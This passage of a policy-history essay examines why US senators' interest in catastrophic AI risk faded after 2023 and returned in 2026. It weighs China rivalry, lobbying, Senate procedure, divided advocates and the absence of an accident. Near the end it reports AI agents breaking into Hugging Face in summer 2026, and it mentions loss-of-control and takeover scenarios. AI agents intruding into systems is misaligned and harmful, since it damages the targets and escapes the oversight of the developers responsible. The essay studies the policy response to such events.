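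Senators also had less need to act while Biden's executive order was in force. After the roadmap's release, the German Marshall Fund's *Can American Democracy Rise to the Competitiveness Challenge?* argued that Congress could move deliberately because federal agencies were already carrying out the order. On this account, Congress was dividing the work with the executive branch, which looked reasonable in May 2024 but much less so after Trump revoked the order.

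The investor Marc Andreessen gave some evidence from private conversations. In July 2023 he said that the "exact same person" in Washington would express completely different views on AI in two conversations if China came up in only one, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. In the conversation that included China, the official wanted American companies to succeed. Andreessen opposed AI regulation and invested in the industry, so he had an interest in believing that the argument about China worked. By his account, it overcame officials' hostility to big technology companies, but he did not describe anyone who had stopped fearing extinction.

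### What the argument about China could not pass

Invoking China does not seem to have been enough to turn the Senate's AI proposals into law. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Romney's bill and the bill on the AI Safety Institute all had language aimed at foreign rivals, and all three failed, although Romney's had little time to pass.

Congress never provided the 32 billion dollars for the spending programme, which is harder to reconcile with the view that rivalry with China defeated the warning. If it had, the main request justified by that rivalry should have succeeded. Rounds had proposed spending 8 billion dollars in the first year, 16 billion in the second and 32 billion in the third, according to Beacon Global Strategies. When the roadmap came out, he said China was probably spending about ten times as much as the United States on AI development, Lincoln Daily News' *US senators unveil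 AI policy roadmap, seek government funding boost* reported.

Defenders of the China explanation can reasonably reply that passing a budget takes many votes, while a few determined senators can stop a bill, so an argument can be strong enough to block regulation but too weak to win funding. This would explain why both regulation and funding failed. It also makes China less important, because almost any objection shared by a few senators could have blocked the same bills.

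The proposed moratorium on state AI laws does not fit the reply well. It needed only a simple majority to pass, but the argument about China did not persuade enough Republicans to give up laws protecting children and musicians.

The argument is also older than the worry about catastrophe. The AI Now Institute found that industry had used the idea of an arms race with China against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability, all of which also failed. Either the argument is very effective, or Congress rarely passes laws that restrain technology companies and these measures failed for other reasons. The record before 2023 is not enough to tell which.

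Timing also weakens the China explanation, because the loudest talk of a race came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) describe a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and include China's rapid progress among its causes. All three were at Andreessen's firm and welcomed the change. The bills of 2024 had already expired when DeepSeek released R1, so rivalry with China explains the policy of 2025 better than the inaction of 2024.

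### Whether safety rules would have cost the lead

Several people central to the episode thought the country could have both safety rules and technological leadership. When Schumer first announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he said he did not want China to get ahead but also wanted "safety and protection", according to *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter published that year by Navigating AI Risks. Amodei and Matheny both proposed combining export controls with domestic rules.

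Navigating AI Risks called the choice between regulating and competing a false dilemma. It argued that American companies were well ahead, that the chip controls would keep them ahead, and that China was restraining its own industry. Xi Jinping's 2021 crackdown on technology companies had cut their market value by about a trillion dollars, and from 2022 companies had to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms to the government. Eric Schmidt, by contrast, had said before 2023 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

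Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, described a similar situation but reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that the United States was developing 73 per cent of large language models and China 15 per cent, and that private AI investment in 2023 was 67.2 billion dollars in the United States and 7.8 billion in China. Rounds had said China was spending ten times more than the United States, but he may have meant government money alone. The commentary warned that the American lead might not last and called for light-touch regulation.

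The commentary's evidence on the cost of rules came from Europe, where it put compliance with the AI Act at about 400,000 euros per company. That sum could hurt a start-up, but it would be trivial for a company able to train one of the largest models, and the commentary accepts that such costs tend not to affect big firms. The figure is therefore weak evidence against licences limited to the most capable models. Senators needed an estimate of how long a licence would delay a release and how quickly China could take advantage of the delay, but neither side supplied one.

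Some also dispute that China is running the same race. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, identifies numerous ways to challenge the comparison with the Cold War. These criticisms bear on whether the policy was wise, but they do not show that rivalry had little influence, since senators could have acted on a false belief.

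### Absorption and displacement

Senators dropped some parts of the 2023 warning and restated others. A risk is displaced when policymakers drop it and absorbed when it survives in altered form inside another policy.

| Part of the warning | What had become of it by the end of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people build weapons | Government testing, and grounds for blocking a release in Romney's bill | Absorbed |
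| AI starts a nuclear war | A statement of policy in the defence law | Absorbed |
| Developers reach AGI | Monitoring of adversaries' progress, and possible classification, in the roadmap | Absorbed, with an adversary as the main danger |
| People lose control of AI | Missing from the roadmap; Romney's bill barred required tests for it | Displaced |
| Rival countries agree on limits | Missing from the roadmap and from Romney's bill | Displaced |

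Absorption had advantages for people worried about catastrophe. It probably helped the AI Safety Institute's work on weapons risks survive the change of president, because that work already counted as national security. Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, welcomed the roadmap's recognition of the risks from AGI but wanted faster action. He still described the aim as reining in an "AI arms race" (Tegmark 2024).

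The drawback was that the new policy addressed a different danger. Export controls keep chips from China but do not restrain an American laboratory that is losing control of its own model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have even treated misalignment as a reason to race, arguing that if somebody is going to build a dangerous system, the more careful country should build it first. That argument may be sound if a lead gives the country time for safety work, but its care brings no benefit if it uses the whole lead to stay ahead.

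Cruz gave an extreme example in 2025, when he asked Elon Musk how likely it was that machines would take over the world. Musk put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent within ten years. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", according to Government Technology. He was joking, but his reply treated the robots as weapons that a country would control. In Musk's scenario nobody would control them, so Americans would be no better off if the robots were American.

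Rivalry with China better explains why Romney's group dropped international coordination later in 2024 than why it had earlier left out tests for loss of control. The group still wanted international coordination when it left out those tests, and the practical case for starting with weapons is enough to account for that choice. Rivalry, or the wish to appeal to Republicans who cared about it, was the most likely cause of the later change.

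This second loss may have had effects outside Congress. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it is plausible that each country's talk of winning weakens the people in the other who want restraint.

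### Which audience had to agree

Who has to accept a securitizing claim depends on the measure it is meant to justify. Officials who wanted to cut China off from advanced chips had to persuade the President and the Commerce Department, which already had the legal power to do it. Licensing American models would have required persuading a committee chair, usually 60 senators, a majority of the House and the President. The warning about a shared threat therefore had to persuade many more people than the warning about China did.

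That audience largely found the speakers credible. Rounds called the people behind the pause letter "really bright". JD Vance, then an Ohio senator, told Fox News that "these guys know what they're talking about" and was inclined to agree that the country should be cautious.

Fewer accepted the threat. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that many American policymakers recognized extreme risks from both misuse and loss of control, and quotes one saying that the country could not ignore warnings about the end of humanity. But Cruz dismissed "Terminator-style fearmongering". A participant in the second forum compared the attitude he met there to climate denial and told reporters he felt as if he were in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians ignore a comet heading for Earth.

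Very few senators accepted an exceptional measure. The two licensing frameworks and Romney's bill had seven sponsors in total. In securitization theory, the shared-threat claim therefore remained a securitizing move, meaning a claim its audience had not accepted. Rounds's response shows where China mattered most. He accepted that the speakers were experts and might be right, but he rejected the pause because China would not join it.

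*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist an abstract threat when it contradicts their direct experience, as it does with everyday commercial AI, and accept it more easily when they have no such experience. This explains the chip controls well, but it explains the response to the extinction warning less well. No senator had any experience of superhuman AI, yet most still preferred to discuss deepfakes and children's safety. Apparently such a threat also needs an institution ready to act on it, and only the warning about China had one.

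Guo and Zhang (*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, 2026) attribute the American response to more than rivalry. They mapped which words occur close together in official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, the most connected term was "risk", followed by "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". "Safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang conclude that American institutions treat even an existential threat as a set of probabilities to manage sector by sector, while leaving room for the market.

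Their conclusion matches IBM's case for regulating uses of AI, and much of what the House task force recommended. But their method compares how three jurisdictions regulate AI using only texts that officials published, so it cannot show why senators never wrote a licensing bill. The results also depend on which documents the collection included.

By 2026 Thune was negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, even though rivalry with China was at least as intense as it had been in 2024. Because the rivalry never eased, it cannot by itself explain why interest in catastrophic risk rose, fell and rose again. It better explains the terms on which senators were willing to take up the subject, such as Thune's assurance that his bill would not make the country lose its lead.

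## Lobbying, Senate procedure, divided advocates and the lack of an accident

Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why senators' interest in catastrophic AI risk rose and fell. Lobbying by companies may have dissuaded Congress from passing binding rules. The Senate's procedures stop almost every bill, whatever its subject. The people asking for rules disagreed about which harms mattered, and no serious AI accident had yet happened. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different predictions about which bills would pass and when Congress would return to the subject.

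### The growth of AI lobbying

If lobbying decided the outcome, Congress should have passed the bills AI companies supported and dropped the ones they opposed. The number of organisations lobbying on AI did grow fast. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, searches lobbying disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, used a wider definition that included driverless vehicles and facial recognition.

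| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Clients lobbying on AI-related issues (Public Citizen) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 272 |
| 2023 | 451 to 460, depending on the date of the count | 566 |
| 2024 | 648 | – |
| 2025 | 774 | – |

Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) gives the OpenSecrets figure for 2022 and the lowest figure for 2023. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives the figure for 2024, and Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* gives the figure for 2025. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* also reports that 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023 represented corporate interests.

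Probably few of these organisations were lobbying about extinction. Technology companies hired only a fifth of the lobbyists in Public Citizen's count. The Chamber of Commerce hired the most, 81, and Intuit, which makes tax software, came second with 64, just ahead of Microsoft. Insurers, carmakers and hospitals also hired lobbyists. Hospitals care a good deal about rules on how they may use AI, but licensing the few largest models would hardly have affected them. The growth in lobbying is therefore better evidence about why rules on everyday uses of AI failed than about why licensing failed.

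Lobbying also grows when an issue gets more attention, so heavy lobbying can be a sign that officials are about to regulate as well as a reason they don't. The number of people who lobbied the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when Biden signed his executive order. Public Citizen itself attributes the increase partly to the order.

Many AI companies said publicly that they would cooperate with regulation, but in closed meetings they tended to favour permissive or voluntary rules, according to Henshall. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because disclosure forms list the subjects and bills that lobbyists raised but not what they said about them. Still, the account fits what some companies later did publicly. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the 2024 bill for a voluntary AI Safety Institute, and none of them is on record as pressing for the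 office Romney proposed, which would have had the power to block releases. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous.

Even in 2023, leading AI companies disagreed in public about what regulation they would accept. Altman and Microsoft asked for licences, and IBM opposed them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June that he was against AI licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A month later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the Senate to require tests before release.

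ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. This infers the campaign's effect from the outcome, but most bills fail even without a campaign against them, and lobbyists have an incentive to take credit.

Two bills are a better test of the explanation. The AI Safety Institute bill had the support of the largest AI companies and failed, as did the CREATE AI Act, which Microsoft also backed. In 2025 technology companies and their allies wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. So the companies could not get what they asked for, at least when it needed a vote in Congress.

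The best reply is that companies don't need votes when their aim is to prevent a law. A lobbyist who persuades a senator's staff to replace a licence with a voluntary standard leaves no failed bill as evidence, and a company can endorse a weak bill without spending the money and favours needed to pass it. This may well have happened in some offices, and it would explain why the proposals became weaker as they approached a vote. But Cruz did more to stop the institute bill than any company is known to have done.

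### Few laws of any kind

The failure of AI bills needs a special explanation only if they failed more often than other bills. The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, enacted 274 laws, according to the numbering in the National Archives' *118th Congress*. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, counts 19,316 bills introduced, so about 1.4 per cent became law. His total seems to include resolutions that could not become law, which would make the true share slightly higher.

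VCU RISE, a university policy institute, cites a Brennan Center tally of more than 150 AI bills in the same two years, none of which became law. At the general rate of 1.4 per cent, only about two of 150 bills would become law. If each bill had an independent 1.4 per cent chance, the probability of none becoming law would be 0.986 to the power of 150, or about 12 per cent. This estimate is rough, because bills are not independent and many laws are trivial, but it shows that the failure of all the AI bills is weak evidence of any particular resistance to them.

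The zero is also a little misleading, because a bill's text can become law inside a larger one. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, found that this happened to hundreds of bills, most often through the annual defence act. They list the AI ACCORD Act of Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, among the bills whose language Congress largely absorbed into other laws. Mike Rounds had two bills of his own enacted, both naming post offices, but language from five others became law through other members' bills. Text passed this way has to fit the larger law and be acceptable to everyone able to remove it. That favours small defence measures over something like a licensing agency, which would have been large and contentious.

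The hearings and forums also came at a poor time. Nearly all of those held in 2023 fell in the first session, which produced only 34 of the 274 laws. Republicans held the House, Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and House Republicans removed their own Speaker in October. When Schumer's second forum met on 24 October, the House still had no Speaker and could not pass anything. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributed much of the low output to divided government and the rest to Republican infighting.

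Schumer's forums created another difficulty because no committee was responsible for acting on the results. AI falls within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen congressional committees, according to the Federal Bar Association. The forums gave four senators a great deal of information, but a committee chair who had not attended had no particular reason to use it. In a conference poster on why the United States has no AI safety law, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tracked 150 AI bills introduced between 2017 and August 2025. Of these, 89 had stalled in committee and three had passed, none of them on AI safety. However, most bills on any subject stop in committee, and the poster's headline comparison between AI bills and all bills does not match its own counts.

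Gary Peters's record shows that Senate procedure still allowed some bipartisan bills to pass. Peters, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee and had co-written the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, introduced 152 bills in the same unproductive Congress. Of these, 34 passed the Senate and 15 became law, more than any other senator achieved by Volden and Wiseman's measure. Apart from bills naming post offices, each of the 15 had a Republican cosponsor. A modest, bipartisan measure on catastrophic risk from a well-placed committee chair might have passed, as the 2022 law had, though that law required only reports and plans.

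Romney and others blamed the election year, and the calendar did matter. The Commerce Committee approved the institute bill on July 31, the Senate then left for August, and few working weeks remained before November. But Volden and Wiseman find that senators tend to get more of their bills enacted in a Congress that ends with their own re-election, and they count Cruz and Hawley in 2024 as examples. The election hurt the institute bill mainly because its result gave Republicans a reason to stop negotiating and wait.

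Executive Order 14110 probably also made it easier for senators to delay legislation, because they could leave the subject to the agencies while it was in force, but it was probably not the cause of the delay. If it had been the main reason, supporters should have hurried to legislate once Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Instead, Hawley and Blumenthal waited eight months to introduce their testing bill, and the 2024 institute bill did not come back to the Senate until February 2026.

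Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced a bill for their licensing regime, and procedure cannot explain this omission, the most important one. Any senator can introduce a bill without a committee, a Speaker or 60 votes, and Marco Rubio introduced 251 in that Congress. The obstacles ahead may have discouraged Blumenthal and Hawley, but senators introduce thousands of bills they know will fail, to stake out a position. Procedure is a good explanation for what happened to the institute bill, which reached the calendar too late for a vote. The lack of a licensing bill has more to do with the two senators' lack of allies and the choices they had not made.

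### Present harms against extinction

Some people who wanted Congress to act on AI thought other advocates were steering it toward the wrong risks. One camp worried about harms already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud, while the other worried about extinction or loss of control. In the summer of 2023, a George Washington University institute that studies data and democracy noted that this division had reached Congress (IDDP, 2023). Most bills in the previous Congress had dealt with what people now called "near-term risks". The new bills acknowledged both kinds of risk but took a "scattered approach".

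The dispute was partly about evidence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". The dispute was also about money. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that a foundation worried about catastrophic risk was paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

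The foundation was Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it had set aside $2,869,940 for a fellowship in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022). A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. By the autumn of 2023 Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who ran the forums with Schumer. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked in Blumenthal's office. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do the same.

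Critics quoted by Politico made two objections. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, who had attended the first forum, feared the network would steer senators away from bias, misinformation and privacy and towards licences, which only the leading companies could afford.

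Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, also answered the point about licences, arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the companies with the most money and leave small firms alone. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment in Anthropic to philanthropy.

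The reply answers some of the charge. No evidence has emerged that the fellows were serving the companies, and Levine's point holds for a licence that covers only the largest models. The claim about screening is weaker. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Even a fair selection would have given senators more advice about one set of dangers than about another. Congress had few experts of its own, so The Chronicle of Philanthropy could describe Horizon more kindly, as a bridge between policy and technology.

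The network seems to have helped put licensing on the agenda. In April 2023, a month before Altman's testimony, Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and said that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. But that influence did not carry through to the outcome. Although all three of Schumer's partners had a Horizon fellow, they signed a roadmap that did not recommend licences and barely mentioned existential risk.

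There is little evidence that the quarrel itself did damage. If it had, measures that both camps wanted should have done better than measures that only one wanted. But both Russell and the leaders of the AI Now Institute asked for companies to prove their products safe before release, and Congress did nothing about it. Present-harm advocates had also been asking for a federal privacy law for years before anybody in the Senate talked about extinction, so the newcomers who warned of extinction can hardly have caused the failure to pass one.

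The quarrel probably mattered more because it gave opponents arguments. In July 2024 Cruz complained that AI entrepreneurs were placing former employees in government. He may not have taken this complaint from Politico, but its story supported his case. The Washington Examiner was still covering the subject in 2025, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A senator who wanted a reason to distrust warnings about catastrophe could now question who had funded them instead of evaluating them.

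A more united movement would still have had to compete for Congress's time. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress might give the subject only "one shot" before moving on. If senators dealt with AI only once, each camp had good reason to fear the other's priorities.

### Worry without a disaster

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster can open one by making a problem impossible to ignore. The window closes when the event fades from memory, the people involved fail to agree, or they feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

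The economist Anthony Downs had described the public's side of this in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. In his issue-attention cycle, people become alarmed about a problem and confident that they can solve it. Then they learn how much they would have to give up to solve it, and their interest shifts to something newer. Downs thought this was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem and its causes also benefit many people. Catastrophic AI risk met both conditions in 2023, since nobody had suffered from it and millions of people enjoyed using chatbots.

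On this account, the 2023 window was unusual because it was opened by a product launch, ChatGPT, and by the predictions in the two public statements that followed. These led senators to hold hearings, but a prediction has no victims, no date and no cause that an investigation can establish. Senators who put off a decision faced no visible consequences. The explanation therefore predicts roughly what happened, which is that Congress gave the issue attention but passed no law, and that attention would then decline until something went wrong.

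The Senate's interest in catastrophic AI risk faded even though the public was worried about AI. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed a risk to humanity. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was still 50 per cent in June 2025, after the Senate had lost interest. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

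Polls suggest that AI was a low priority for the public. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in the spring of 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only about 4 per cent picked AI, and nuclear war came first. Most people in the same survey worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Before the 2024 election, Gallup asked voters how much each of 22 issues would matter to their choice of president. The list included relations with China but not AI. Gallup chose the issues, so the omission is indirect evidence of voters' priorities, but Gallup evidently did not expect many votes to depend on AI.

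A senator could therefore conclude from the polls that a clear majority would support rules on AI but almost nobody would punish him for failing to pass them. Downs's cycle also fits Congress better than it fits the public, because people stayed as worried about AI between 2023 and 2025 while their senators moved on to other things.

The one AI law that Congress enacted, the Take It Down Act of 2025, supports the explanation on a smaller scale, because it dealt with a harm that already had identifiable victims. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted law on the selective list kept by Steptoe (2026). But visible harm is not enough to make Congress act. Before 2025, AI had contributed to false arrests and cloned voices had misled voters, and Congress passed no law on either. The Take It Down Act also put no limits on building models.

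Defenders of the other explanations can argue that Congress sometimes acts before a disaster, citing the 2022 chip controls and several state AI laws. But the chip controls needed no vote, and state legislatures have fewer ways to block a bill. Congress passed the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk when COVID-19 was still a recent memory. This fits Kingdon's account, since a real disaster helped pass a measure that also covered hypothetical ones.

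### What changed in 2026

Attention returned in 2026 even though several of the supposed obstacles remained, which is the closest this episode comes to a test of whether those obstacles had caused it to fade.

| Possible cause | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Strong | At least as strong |
| Lobbying on AI | 648 organisations in 2024 | Follows a record year in 2025 |
| Productivity of Congress | 274 laws in two years | On pace in spring for about 130 |
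| Advocates | Openly divided | Broad coalition letter in September |
| Serious incidents | None on record | Break-ins by AI agents in the summer |
| The President | Issued an order with reporting duties | Opposed new rules |

Lobbying had kept growing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbying firms earned almost 130 million dollars from AI-related work in 2025. A quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once that year, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Congress had become even less productive, although one party now controlled both chambers and the White House. TribLive reported that Congress had enacted 79 laws in fourteen and a half months and was heading for the lowest total since at least 1973–74, though output usually picks up towards the end of a Congress.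 Members of both parties still proposed bills on catastrophic risk within weeks of the break-ins.

That strengthens the case that the lack of an accident explains at least why senators lost interest. If rivalry, lobbying or procedure had been the cause, interest should have stayed low while those conditions persisted. The advocates' new unity was also more likely a response to the incidents than the reason senators noticed them, because the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, while Amodei's essay calling for slower development and the coalition's letter both came in September. Cruz had called the existential dangers "all theoretical" in 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 he was negotiating over a power to block releases.

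The break-ins killed nobody. A focusing event apparently did not need to be a catastrophe, only a real case of AI agents doing serious damage that their developer had failed to prevent. Hawley and Blumenthal could also ask for a vote on a bill they had introduced ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In Kingdon's terms, the earlier work had produced proposals that were ready when a problem arose, so the failed efforts of 2023 and 2024 were of some use.

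The absence of a law by early December 2026 supports the explanations other than the lack of an accident. An accident had brought the subject back, but Cruz could still block Warner's bill with a single objection, the two parties could still fail to agree on the state laws, and the President could still discourage his own party. Lobbying and procedure seem to explain why attention does not lead to law better than they explain why attention fades. Division among advocates seems the weakest explanation, because they were more united in 2026 than in 2023 but had not yet achieved more, though three months is a short time to judge by.

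A single revival of interest cannot show whether the lack of an accident was why interest had faded, because too much else changed at the same time. The models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, which could have worried senators even without a break-in. The heads of leading companies were asking for a slower pace. Voters were angry about data centres, and with an election coming, members might gain from looking tough on technology companies. Nobody can observe how Congress would have acted that summer with the same models but no incident, or with the incident but no rivalry with China.

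Congress had already shown some interest before the break-ins. In the second half of 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Those two measures suggest that some of the revival would have come anyway, more slowly and with fewer sponsors. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much of it would have.
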